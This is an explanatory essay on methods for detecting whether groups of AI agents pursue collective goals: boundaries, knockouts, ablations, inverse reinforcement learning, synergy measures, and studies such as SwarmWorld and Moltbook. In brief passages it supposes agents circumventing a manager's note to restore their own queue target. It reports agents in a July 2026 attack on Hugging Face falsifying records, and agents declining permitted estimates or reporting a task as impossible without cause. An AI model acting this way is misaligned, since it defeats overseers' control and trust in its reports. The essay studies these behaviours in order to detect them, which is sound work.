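Suppose the manager tosses a coin every hour to choose "fast" or "slow", and the agents follow her choice in the next hour. For the agents alone, *A*\* is 0 and *nC* is 1 bit. Including the manager raises *A*\* to 1 bit and lowers *nC* to 0, which is a good reason to include her. But the office also has a lamp that is on every other hour. Although the lamp has nothing to do with the jobs, including it too raises *A*\* to 2 bits, because its present state perfectly predicts its next one.

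Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their scores never fall as the boundary widens, and say that finding a precise boundary would require a penalty for size. A fixed penalty per variable wouldn't separate the lamp from the manager, since each adds exactly one bit. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* states a stricter rule, under which any addition to an individual must make its future harder to predict. No addition can lower *A*\*, so that rule needs a different score or a penalty.

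Regulation causes a further difficulty, because the better a group holds its variable steady, the less that variable contributes to the score. A queue that never leaves 100 has an *A*\* of zero because there is no uncertainty to reduce.

The theory also links colonies to different quantities in its 2014 and 2020 versions. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, expected colonies to have a high value of *A*\* − *A*, where *A* is what the system's own state adds once we know its surroundings. The 2020 version calls *A* "colonial individuality". A group could easily score high on one measure and low on the other.

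### Fitting a single agent

An investigator could also try many boundaries, fit the best goal-based model to each and keep the boundary whose model most improves on the member-level models. This method needs a log, a list of candidate boundaries and a list of candidate goals. Samengo thinks observers do something like this informally when they search the world for a part they can treat as an agent.

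A large group has more actions to predict than a small one, so their total scores aren't comparable. Every model should instead predict the same thing, such as the number of jobs completed in the next hour. The search can also find patterns that are only luck. If a coincidence has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing at each boundary, a search of 4,094 boundaries would find about four on average. The investigator should therefore choose the boundary using one part of the log and check it on another.

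Even if a goal reliably predicts a group's behavior, we may still not know whose goal it is. "The manager wants 100 jobs waiting, and the agents obey her note" predicts the length of the queue exactly as well as "the manager and agents together want 100 jobs waiting".

### People, programs and shared files

Many groups of AI agents need a person to approve their steps. She steers the work if she rejects steps that would let the queue grow, but not if she approves everything within seconds, even though work would stop without her. An investigator could test this by submitting pairs of proposals that differ only in their effect on the queue and comparing how often she approves each kind.

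Someone who sets a target in January and never looks at it again is not helping to maintain it in June. She has a stronger case for being counted as part of the collective if she revises the target in response to what the agents do.

An orchestrating program, which divides up the work and assigns it, may make all the adjustments. Leaving it out of the collective would hide them, but including it could lead the investigator to credit the whole group with one program's goal. The investigator can guard against this by also testing whether the orchestrator alone pursues the goal.

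A shared memory or message board isn't a member, since it is neither an AI system nor a person, but its contents often belong inside the boundary. If the investigator leaves *b* out of version B, the agents seem to change speed for no reason.

It is harder to decide whether a tool belongs to the collective. According to *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), Smart used the revised version of Craver's test to argue that a wearable holographic device was part of a person's thinking about the structure of proteins. Hallgren asks when a language model that summarises people's discussions stops being their tool and becomes an agent in the group. One useful check would be to swap the names of the options in a discussion and have the model summarise it again. If the new summary favours the option with the same name as before, the model is adding a preference that didn't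 come from the participants' arguments. This would show that the model influences the group, but not that it is pursuing a goal.

### Copies, short-lived members and overlapping groups

Comparing the contents of two exact copies cannot tell them apart, so *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) distinguishes them by experiment. It uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, and counts two copies of a pattern as separate individuals if changing one has almost no effect on the other.

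An investigator studying several instances of one language model could add a line to one instance's context and see whether the others behave differently. If the others don't, the instances are separate for this purpose, even if their answers are similar. Changing the model's weights would affect all of them, so the result depends on what the investigator changes.

Doubrovinski also allows an individual to replace its entire contents, provided that each step changes little and the effects of earlier disturbances carry forward. In the ship of Theseus puzzle, workers replace a ship's planks one at a time and build a second ship from the discarded planks. On this account, one individual has split into two, and there is no further fact about which ship is the original.

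Members that exist for an hour can belong to a lasting group in the same way. Suppose an operator replaces one of ten agents every six minutes. If an instruction that one agent left in the shared file at noon still affects the work at two o'clock, something has persisted even though every agent has been replaced. If the operator instead restarts all ten at once with empty contexts and files, it is more sensible to call them a new group. According to a comparison that Doubrovinski describes as provisional, Krakauer and colleagues' measures do not handle such turnover because they follow a fixed set of variables. An investigator could partly avoid this problem by tracking positions, such as "whichever agent is third on the rota", instead of particular agents.

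A member can also belong to two groups. Suppose four of the ten agents also serve a second queue and leave the first whenever the second fills up. If no agent can complete more than nine jobs an hour, the other six can complete at most 54, and the first queue grows. Their departure is an outside disturbance that the group fails to counteract if we draw the boundary around the first queue's agents, but it may be a sensible way to divide the agents if we draw the boundary around both queues. Hallgren raises the same problem for AI traders active in thousands of markets at once. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face likewise have to decide whether to count agents that took no part as members.

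### A queue with a human manager

The manager who writes the note is part of the mechanism, but the goal may be hers alone. Observing the agents while she is away can help settle this in a way that leaving her off the list of members can't. If the investigator overlooks her while she is at work, the log shows ten agents whose queue keeps returning to 100. But if she goes on holiday and the note stays at 1, a rise to 80 arrivals an hour takes the queue to 140, so the agents don't regulate it to 100 without her.

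With the manager present, we could reasonably describe the eleven as a collective with a human member or as a person using ten agents as tools. Replacing her with someone who knows nothing about the target would help to decide. If the queue then settles at 130, the target was probably the first manager's own. If it returns to 100, something else has preserved the target.

That something could be a written policy or a boss who wants 100, in which case the boundary was too narrow. It could also be the agents themselves, if their reports describe every other queue length as a fault. This would be better evidence of a collective goal, because the agents would be helping to influence the person who directs them. But both managers may have chosen 100 independently because they like round numbers.

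A stricter test is to ask the new manager to aim for a queue of 120. At 80 arrivals an hour, setting *b* to 2 would hold it at that length. If the queue stays at 120 and the agents carry on working, they are behaving like tools. If they keep pressing her to restore the old length, or get around the note and bring the queue back to 100, the goal isn't hers alone. Persuading the manager would then not be enough to get a shorter queue.

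### Discovered or chosen?

Krakauer and colleagues hope that the boundaries of individuals are there to be discovered. They want a procedure that would let visitors to another planet identify its individuals with little prior knowledge of what lived there. Samengo says that observers make agents by choosing where to draw boundaries, much as tailors choose where to cut. She says a plant seems to grow partly because we count the new leaves each spring as part of the plant and the dead ones on the ground as dirt. She accepts that the underlying processes go on whether or not anybody divides them up.

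Doubrovinski's work gives some support to both sides. Its definitions do not depend on how an observer encodes the system, but they take as given which parts an experimenter can change independently. For one simple rule, which copies every pattern outwards in four directions, no region is better isolated from its surroundings than any other of the same shape, so there is no natural boundary to find.

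For groups of AI agents, the investigator seems to choose the question and then discover much of the answer. The investigator can study queue length or refunds, over hours or months, and the logs don't determine which. Once the investigator has chosen, whether the queue returns to 100 when the manager is away is a matter of fact.

Investigators should therefore report verdicts for several boundaries, and list those boundaries before seeing the results. For the queue with a manager, a report on the rise to 80 arrivals an hour might look like this.

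| Inside the boundary | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, with the note fixed at 1 | Queue settles at 140 | They do not regulate it to 100 |
| Manager and note | She changes *b* until the queue is at 100 | She pursues the goal, using the agents |
| Manager, note and agents | Queue returns to 100 | The whole regulates the queue; a change of manager would help show whose goal it is |
| Manager, note, agents and customers | Queue returns to 100 | None, because the disturbance came from inside |

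## Removing members, replacing them and cutting their communication

When the manager goes on holiday, an observer finds out what the ten agents do without her. An investigator can arrange such absences on purpose. A *knockout* removes one or more members, and a *replacement* puts a different member in the same position. A *communication ablation* cuts or freezes some channels between members but leaves the members running. Accidents can have similar effects, as when the agents attacking Hugging Face in July 2026 lost coordinators, but nobody controls what else changes during an accident.

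| Experiment | What changes | What stays fixed | A collective goal predicts | Separate work predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | The number of members | Workload, channels, instructions | The others adjust until the outcome returns | The outcome shifts because the missing members' work is gone |
| Replacement | Who fills a position | Workload, files, permissions | The outcome still recovers from disturbances after the original members have gone | The outcome follows the newcomers' habits |
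| Communication ablation | One or more channels | Members and workload | The group recovers less well, if it relied on those channels | Members respond to disturbances as before |

In each experiment, the investigator records the outcome before the change, just after the change and once the outcome has settled, and compares these records with a run in which nothing changed. The interruption itself can have effects, since agents may stop to discuss another agent's disappearance. Pausing an agent for a minute and then letting it resume helps measure these effects.

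### Taking agents out of the queue

Suppose the investigator removes two of the ten agents. As before, no agent can complete more than nine jobs an hour. In version A, the remaining eight complete 8 + 0.4*Q* jobs an hour, so the queue settles at 130, where 8 + 0.4*Q* = 60. In version B, the queue also grows at first, but the agents raise *b* until it is back at 100. Then 8*b* + 40 = 60, so *b* is 2.5 and each agent completes 7.5 jobs an hour instead of six.

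| Agents left | Version A settles at | Version B settles at | Value of *b* in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 9 | 113 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 130 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 151 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 6 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Keeps rising |

Knockouts can also show whether a single agent does all the regulating in version B. The investigator removes each agent in turn, putting it back before removing the next. Suppose only agent 4 edits the note. When any other agent is missing, agent 4 raises *b* to compensate and the queue returns to 100. When agent 4 is missing, *b* stays at 1 and the queue settles at 113. If the queue returns to 100 whichever agent is missing, at least two agents must be able to regulate it. In version A, the queue settles at 113 whichever agent is missing.

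The recovery may also come from outside the group, because hosting platforms often restart programs that stop. If the platform starts two new agents within a minute, the queue returns to 100 in version A as well, so the investigator has to switch off automatic restarts or count the platform as part of the collective.

### Freezing the note

To test whether the note matters, the investigator can lock it at 1. This has no effect on a quiet day, because 1 is already the right number. But if two agents then leave, the queue settles at 130, as it does in version A.

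| | Ten agents | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can edit the note | 100 | 100 |
| Note locked at 1 | 100 | 130 |

Together, the two changes add 30 jobs to the queue, but an investigator who tried only one at a time would conclude that neither matters. A *factorial design* avoids this mistake because it includes every combination of changes.

A communication channel can also seem unimportant because of the environment in which the group is tested. In *The Impact of Communication and Memory in Hive-based Foraging Agents*, Schermerhorn and Scheutz varied simulated foragers' ability to communicate and remember, and found that in some environments neither ability contributed much to the agents' survival. If an ablation has no effect, the investigator should repeat it in an environment where the group has more need to coordinate.

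The way the investigator cuts the channel also affects the result. If she wipes the note and the agents read a blank as 0, the queue settles at 120 on a quiet day. If she locks the note at 3 on a busy afternoon and arrivals then fall back to 60, the queue settles at 60. Neither result is evidence about coordination, because she has changed the agents' basic speed as well as cut the channel.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* uses two controls. One removes the description of the shared store from the prompt, along with the operations for using it, so the agents can't share information or save anything for themselves. The other gives each agent a private store, which makes a drop in joint success easier to interpret because only the sharing has been removed.

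The equivalent for version B is to give each agent its own copy of the note. If two agents then leave, the queue still returns to 100, as long as all the others watch it and adjust their copies. They don't need to read one another's edits, because each can see in the queue what the others have left undone. Biologists call coordination through traces in a shared environment *stigmergy*, an idea from research on termites building nests. Here it weakens the case for a collective goal, because each agent is regulating the queue by itself, much as each ant may be regulating the temperature of the larvae. If only agent 4 adjusts its copy, the queue settles near 126, because agent 4 reaches its limit of nine jobs an hour.

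Some groups can produce order without messages or memory. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026), each query to a model acts as a particle that sees its neighbours but can't send them anything or remember earlier turns. Such collectives can move from disorder to order if the particles have a source of random variation, but without it they can freeze in a state that is only locally the best. A group that stays in the same state after an ablation may therefore be stuck rather than committed to a goal. In Wang's set-up, researchers can measure how a single particle responds before building any collective, then predict how the collective should behave if its behaviour comes only from these individual responses.

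Random variation matters especially for copies of one model. Suppose ten identical agents always respond to the same information in the same way and at the same time. If they all see that server A is idle, they all move there, find it crowded and all move back. Cutting their messages could produce this pattern even if they never had a collective goal.

### Backups, fatal damage and joint effects

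Geneticists have used knockouts for decades and know their weaknesses well. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and under favorable laboratory conditions, deleting just one of them usually doesn't kill the cell. Many of the genes it can survive without are still useful, but another gene can take over their function or the cell doesn't need them in those conditions. Deleting two genes together is sometimes fatal even though deleting either one alone is harmless.

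Damage that stops everything is equally uninformative. Revoking all the agents' passwords would stop the work whatever the group was pursuing, and if six of the ten queue agents were removed, neither version could keep up. It is better to remove a little at a time and look for the largest loss from which the group recovers.

Removing one member at a time can miss members that back each other up. Suppose agents 4 and 7 both edit the note, and either edit is enough. All ten single removals then end with 100 waiting jobs, and only removing both agents leaves the queue at 130. With ten agents, there are 45 pairs to test and 1,024 possible combinations of present and absent members.

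The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, condenses these combinations into one number for each member. Let *v*(*S*) be the outcome when only the members in the set *S* take part, and imagine the members joining one at a time. Then

Shapley value of member *i* = average over all joining orders of [*v*(earlier members and *i*) − *v*(earlier members)].

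We can apply this to the note by keeping all ten agents working but letting only those in *S* edit it. We then raise arrivals to 80 an hour and set *v* to 1 if the queue returns to 100 and 0 if it doesn't. The next table compares the two backups with a partnership, in which agent 4 proposes each change and agent 7 has to approve it.

| | Backups | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| *v* with neither agent | 0 | 0 |
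| *v* with only one of them | 1 | 0 |
| *v* with both | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from excluding one of them | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |

The interaction is the effect of having both agents minus the effects of having each alone. The Shapley value shows that the backups contribute, but it doesn't distinguish them from partners, so the investigator should also report the interaction.

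With 200 agents, there are too many combinations to test. The investigator can instead estimate Shapley values from a random sample of joining orders, or treat all the agents in one role as a single member, since four roles have only 16 combinations. She also has to choose *v* carefully, because if *v* measured jobs completed, every agent that completed many jobs would get a high value, whether or not the group was pursuing a goal.

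### Compensation by selfish members

Even a clear recovery may have a member-level explanation. In the example of the ten selfish agents on two servers, each server has five agents and B has a constant delay of 6 seconds. If the investigator removes three agents from A, three from B move over, so A has five again. Each moved only because A had become faster. The final arrangement shows this because, with seven agents left, equal sharing would put three or four on A, and the lowest total delay would put three there.

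*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which compensation would be easy to see. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*. The pool reaches exactly 120 if everyone gives 2 every round, so agents with a fixed habit of giving 2 would appear to be aiming for the target. The paper examines whether language-model agents adjust their cooperation to the situation or rely on fixed habits, and its title suggests that they rely on habits.

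An experimenter could tell the difference by removing one player after five rounds in which each player gave 2. The pool would then hold 60. If the other five kept giving 2, it would reach only 110. They could bring it to 120 if each of them gave 4 in one of the remaining rounds.

Whether this would be evidence of a collective goal depends on *p*. Each remaining player has 30 units. If *p* is 0.9 and the others keep giving 2, a selfish player should make up the whole shortfall by giving 4 every round, because it will keep 10 units for certain, while giving nothing would leave it with 3 on average. But if *p* is 0.1, giving nothing leaves it with 27 on average, and paying an equal share of what the pool needs leaves it with 18. Making up the shortfall at *p* = 0.1 would therefore be better evidence that the group was pursuing the target, although each player might value the target individually.

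### Faulty members and team structure

A member can also stay in place and do its job badly. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested six multi-agent systems on four tasks while introducing mistakes into agents' responses. Some systems passed work along a chain, some let neighbouring agents talk in both directions, and some were hierarchical, with one agent directing others that could talk to each other. Performance fell least in the hierarchical systems, by 5.5 percent, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 percent for the other two structures. The experimenters then let agents challenge one another's outputs and added an inspector to review and correct messages. These changes recovered up to 96.4 percent of the faulty agents' errors.

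Those results concern performance on tasks the experimenters chose, and an inspector corrects mistakes because it was instructed to. It would be more relevant to collective goals if agents with no instruction to check one another started redoing a faulty agent's work, and changed their methods when the first attempt failed.

The size of the damage doesn't show whether the collective is pursuing a goal either. Suppose one queue agent always reads the queue as 50 jobs shorter than it is. In version A, that agent completes 2.5 fewer jobs an hour at any given queue length, and the queue settles at 105. In version B, if each agent changes *b* in proportion to the error it sees, the other nine agents raise *b* while the faulty one lowers it, and the queue also settles at 105. Removing the faulty agent distinguishes the versions, because the queue then rises to 113 in version A and falls to 100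 in version B.

*Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) found that the same workers, running on the same language model, could produce different collective outcomes when organised under different principles. The choice of model also had a significant effect, but larger models did not always make better teams. These results again concern performance, but they give investigators a reason to keep a team's structure fixed when they replace its members.

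### Replacing the members

An investigator can narrow down what preserves a goal by comparing replacements that differ in which model is used and what it inherits from the original member. With an empty context, a copy of the same model has the original's training but none of its memories, while a different model has neither.

| What might preserve the goal | Same-model copies join one at a time | A different model joins one agent at a time | Same-model copies replace everyone at once and the files are blank |
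|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The model's training | Survives | Probably lost | Survives |
| Shared files | Survives | Survives if the newcomers use them | Lost |
| Habits that members learn from one another | May survive | May survive | Lost |

In version B, every agent's instructions contain the number 100, so it would be no surprise if the target survived replacing every agent. Its survival would be more interesting if no agent's instructions contained it.

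Habits can pass from one set of agents to the next. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents with different information and a limit on how much they could communicate dealt with a simulated emergency. When they could also review events afterwards, sufficiently capable models developed new, non-English languages. New agents could learn these languages, sometimes even when they ran on models too weak to create one.

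A goal could spread to new members in the same way as a language that outlives the agents that made it. An investigator could test for this by waiting until the last original member had left, disturbing the outcome and seeing whether the newcomers restored it.

Groups running on different models may respond differently to the same damage. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a contest between ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and ten running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A software fault stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed it and shared ways around it, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. This is one incident, and it may only show that one model is better at debugging. Moving one GPT agent to the Claude team would help distinguish the effect of individual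 skill from the effect of how the team works.

In another of these tests, 50 agents had three hours to build a thriving civilisation. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and although the penalty was small, the colony abandoned many of its ambitious early tasks. The agents all had the same assignment, but the group did not robustly pursue its original plans.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations lasting minutes or hours are too short to capture changes such as behavioural drift and agents from one model family influencing those from another. An investigator who replaces members over several weeks therefore needs a second group that keeps its members, or she may attribute ordinary drift to the replacements.

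### SwarmWorld

One experiment tested several levels of cuts to communication and also removed every member. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) credits it to Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, the experimenters put 200 language-model agents in a simulated world of 72 by 54 squares, with materials such as chitin, cellulose and seaweed. Droughts, storms and pollution struck periodically. All the agents had the same long-term task of finding resources, running experiments, and building and programming devices to make the environment more resilient. None had an assigned role.

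The experiment had four conditions.

| Condition | Same world | Can copy and reuse others' programs | Can exchange messages, notes, lessons and goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No communication | Yes | Yes | No |
| No explicit culture | Yes | No | No |
| Isolated search | No | No | No |

Without explicit culture, agents could still see that a resource had run low or that a new machine had appeared, but they could not see who had made the machine or which earlier version it came from. For the isolated search, the experimenters put each of 100 agents in its own world and used the best result on each measure.

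After the 200 agents had built a village, the experimenters removed them all and exposed their machines to more droughts, storms and pollution. They then scored how much service the machines as a whole kept providing. The shared world without explicit culture averaged 0.0446, about 25 percent more than the isolated search's 0.0356.

Agents therefore gained an advantage from sharing a world, even without messages or inherited programs. When agents could copy programs, the machines themselves served as a communication channel. Soha describes a case in which an agent built a device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two. Envisioning reports that most reuse of technology began when an agent observed an existing machine, not with a message. Explicit culture increased collaboration,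 but its practical benefits depended on the outcome and the timescale.

The advantage also depended on what the experimenters measured. Isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single best device. The paper, as Downes (2026) quotes it, describes a "bounded form of swarm advantage" that is most useful when agents must build and maintain a whole set of technologies.

The scores measure how well the villages performed, but they are poor evidence for a collective goal. Every agent was gone, so none could compensate for the damage. One could count the machines as part of the collective because their programs kept monitoring and responding to the environment, but the agents had built them to do that. The agents had also been assigned the same task. Some of the advantage might have come from having a wider variety of machines in one place, whether or not the agents that built them took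 account of one another.

The division of labour is more suggestive. Some agents travelled widely to explore and test, while others stayed near the machines to build and maintain them. Soha reports that agents switched roles as needs changed. An experimenter could test this by removing all the maintainers while the village was still running and then damaging some machines. If explorers came back to repair them, the group would have compensated for losing its maintainers.

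But an explorer might repair a machine only because it happened to pass by. The experimenter should therefore damage machines that no explorer is near, and run the test both with and without messages. If repairs happen only when messages are allowed, the agents are probably passing on news of the damage. Location also matters, because the mature society had separate neighbourhoods with local hubs and a few connections between them. The paper calls it "neither a globally synchronized collective nor a collection of independent agents". Removing one hub might stop repairs in its own neighbourhood while repairs continued elsewhere. It would then be more accurate to attribute any goal to the neighbourhood than to all 200 agents.

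## Inferring a collective goal from observation alone

A company won't usually let an outsider switch off half the agents that handle its orders. If the agents belong to thousands of owners, nobody may have the authority to do so. An analyst of a deployed network therefore often has only logs of what the agents did and when. Even if no agent has falsified its records, as some did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, many goals will fit the same log. Agents can also act alike without coordinating.

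### Many goals fit one record

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced, means trying to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers represent the goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why the answer is never unique. Two reasons are familiar from utility functions and Scheffler's thermostat: a function that gives every action the same reward fits any behaviour, and the agent may never have faced a choice where two plausible goals would lead to different actions. A third is that doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent should do.

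Longer logs don't necessarily help identify the goal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe mathematically which reward functions remain possible even with infinite data, for several kinds of data (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022).

Suppose a team of agents can either draft a report or do another job that it values at 7. Software sends out each draft an hour later, but one run in ten crashes first. The team might want drafts and value each at 9, or it might want delivered reports and value each at 10. In the second case, a draft is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the team will always write the report under either goal. If half the runs start to crash and the agents know it, a team that wants deliveries will value a draft at only 5 and switch to the other job, while a team that wants drafts will keep writing them.

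The crash rate acts here as a *discount factor*, the weight an agent gives to later rewards. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove more generally that, for agents whose choices include some randomness, behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to a constant. The theorem concerns a single decision-maker, so applying it to a group assumes that the group acts as one.

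An observer may not need to identify a single reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application. An operator who only wants to know whether the team will draft tomorrow's report can ignore the differences between them. Those differences matter if the operator plans to move the team to less reliable machines, where they could lead to different behavior.

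### Acting alike without coordinating

Agents that run on one model or have similar prompts often make the same choice for the same reason. Agents that run on different models can do this too. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, includes problems that present the same numbers in several stories. In one set of four stories, agents running on Kimi and Qwen both declined to give an estimate for the same two and attempted the other two, although nothing in the data justified declining. *CausalDS* attributes the agreement mostly to the models, which read into the stories meanings that the data did not support.

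A common cause can make independent decisions look coordinated, as with the two scripts that read the same clock. Suppose two agents each refuse 10 percent of refunds under an old prompt and 90 percent under a new one, and each prompt is in force for half the month. Under either prompt, two independent agents would make the same decision 82 percent of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. But each agent refuses half its requests over the whole month, so an analyst who overlooks the prompt change might expect them to agree only half the time and mistake the extra agreement for coordination.

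The analyst can find this out by comparing the agents separately under each prompt, if she knows when the prompt changed. She can also, without disturbing the network, give the logged inputs to a fresh copy of the model that has no contact with the group. If the copy makes the same choices, the agents didn't need to coordinate to make them.

### Information that only the group carries

Observers can use statistical measures to look for a connection that goes beyond similar behaviour. *Synergy* is information about an outcome that is available from several members' states together but not from any one of them. If two agents each choose a server by tossing a coin, we can't tell from one agent's choice whether they are on the same server, but we can from both. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that nobody should call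 a group's behaviour emergent unless it carries synergy about a relevant outcome. They distinguish synergy from redundancy, which is information that several members each carry. Clones that always act alike provide only redundancy.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests for synergy by comparing the whole group with its parts:

score = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

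Here *V*ₜ describes the whole group at time *t*, *X*ₖₜ is the state of member *k*, and *I* is mutual information. The first term measures how well the group's present state predicts its next one. The sum adds up how well each member's state alone predicts that next state. A positive score means the whole predicts better than the parts added together.

Three invented pairs of agents, each using server A or B, show how the score behaves.

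| Pair | *V* | Whole (bits) | Parts added up (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduler puts them together or apart and keeps that arrangement in 95 percent of rounds; a coin toss each round decides who goes where | Together or apart | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Two copies always use the same server and switch in 5 percent of rounds | Which server they use | 0.71 | 1.43 | −0.71 |
| Two agents always end up on different servers, and a coin toss decides who goes where | Together or apart | 0 | 0 | 0 |

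The pair with the scheduler scores highest, although it has no preferred outcome and the scheduler makes every decision. The pair that always stays apart is a better candidate for having a goal, but it scores zero because *V* never changes, which leaves nothing to predict. The copies score below zero because the sum counts their shared information twice. Riedl and Rosas warn that redundancy can make the score negative even when a group has synergy.

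### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl applied the score to groups of ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the group's size. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

If ten agents all guess the same whole number, their guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. With a target of 237, they can alternate between 230 and 240 forever. They can reach 237 if, for example, three of them guess 23 and seven guess 24, but nobody tells them who should guess which number.

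Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave the rules and advised agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The "theory of mind" prompt included a persona and told agents to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

For *V*, Riedl used the group's error, which is the total minus the target. For *X*ₖ, he used an agent's guess minus a tenth of the target. He then compared the real games with two kinds of scrambled data:

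- To break identities, he exchanged guesses among the agents within each round. The totals stayed the same, but no agent kept a consistent role.
- To break alignment in time, he shifted the agents' histories relative to one another. Each agent kept its own pattern of guesses, but the patterns no longer lined up.

A difference from the first kind of scrambled data suggests lasting roles, and one from the second suggests that agents adjusted to events at the same time. Riedl also removed steady trends, because agents that each narrow their guesses over time can look coordinated. For these corrected results, he shuffled the games in blocks of two rounds and kept all ten agents together within each block.

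The *p*-values below give the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-parts score above the scrambled baseline | *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | *p* = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | *p* = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses jointly predict the next group error | No (*p* = 0.97) | No (*p* = 0.85) | Yes (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

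Agents differed from one another more consistently when given personas, and more consistently still with the theory-of-mind prompt. Riedl concludes that the theory-of-mind prompt turned collections of agents into integrated, goal-directed groups. But success rates did not differ significantly among the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, although groups with both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to share an aim and play different roles.

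The results are much less useful for analysing a single network, because the evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups. Only about 3.5 percent of groups had a significant whole-minus-parts score on their own, fewer than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance.

The findings on pairs also depend on how Riedl processed the data. He normally sorted the numbers into two levels, high and low. When he used three levels and removed steady trends, the plain and persona groups showed synergy but the theory-of-mind groups did not (*p* = 0.99). When he instead subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that simply halve the remaining range, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy (*p* = 0.025).

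Even a robust score would show only that a group is integrated, not that it has a goal. Subtracting an assumed target, whether 237 or 400, from every total does not change how well one total predicts the next. The score is therefore the same for any target and cannot be used to identify the number a group is trying to reach. Riedl knew the target because he had set it, and his prompts told every agent to help reach it. He describes synergy as a structural property that also arises in very simple systems, such as some models of contagion. Riedl and Rosas rank detecting synergy as the lowest level of evidence, below finding out where it is, what causes it and whether anyone can control it.

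### Unplanned perturbations

Logs are more informative when they cover a *natural experiment*, an event that changes the agents' circumstances without the analyst arranging it. An outage can remove members, a model update can change every agent that runs on the model, and a new rule can change what each agent gains from its choices. The analyst can then look for the same signs of compensation as after a deliberate perturbation.

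Accidents rarely change only one thing. Suppose an outage takes two of the ten queue agents offline. In version A, where the agents don't regulate the queue, it should grow from 100 jobs to 130. But if the outage also prevents a fifth of customers from sending jobs, arrivals fall from 60 to 48 an hour. The eight remaining agents complete 8 + 0.4*Q* jobs an hour, so the queue stays at 100. An analyst who didn't check arrivals would think the group had compensated for its losses.

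If a developer updates the model that half the agents run on, the other half, which run on a different model, can serve as a comparison group. They show what would have happened without the update, as long as the two halves don't affect each other much.

### Rule changes on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos against humanity. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at regular intervals to carry out a checklist.

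In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook over 40 days. The site's instructions told agents to fetch a file from its server every 30 minutes and follow the steps in it, so one file was a common cause of behaviour across the site. Using archived copies of this and two related files, the researchers identified six changes to the instructions and compared activity before and after each. Four of the changes show how hard natural experiments can be to interpret.

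| Change | What happened | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February: limits on agents' first 24 hours | Actions per new agent on its first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0 | The limits themselves restricted what agents could do |
| 14 February: ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day | Their share fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent |
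| 25 February: puzzles to verify posts, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts on the site rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day | Two changes came at once |
| About 1 March: new checklist, which told agents not to post just because time had passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day | Only four days of data followed |

The ban on cryptocurrency promotion was probably much less effective than it looks. The counts and shares together imply that posts of all kinds in the main community fell by about 80 percent, so most of the drop in cryptocurrency posts would have happened even if their share of all posts had not changed.

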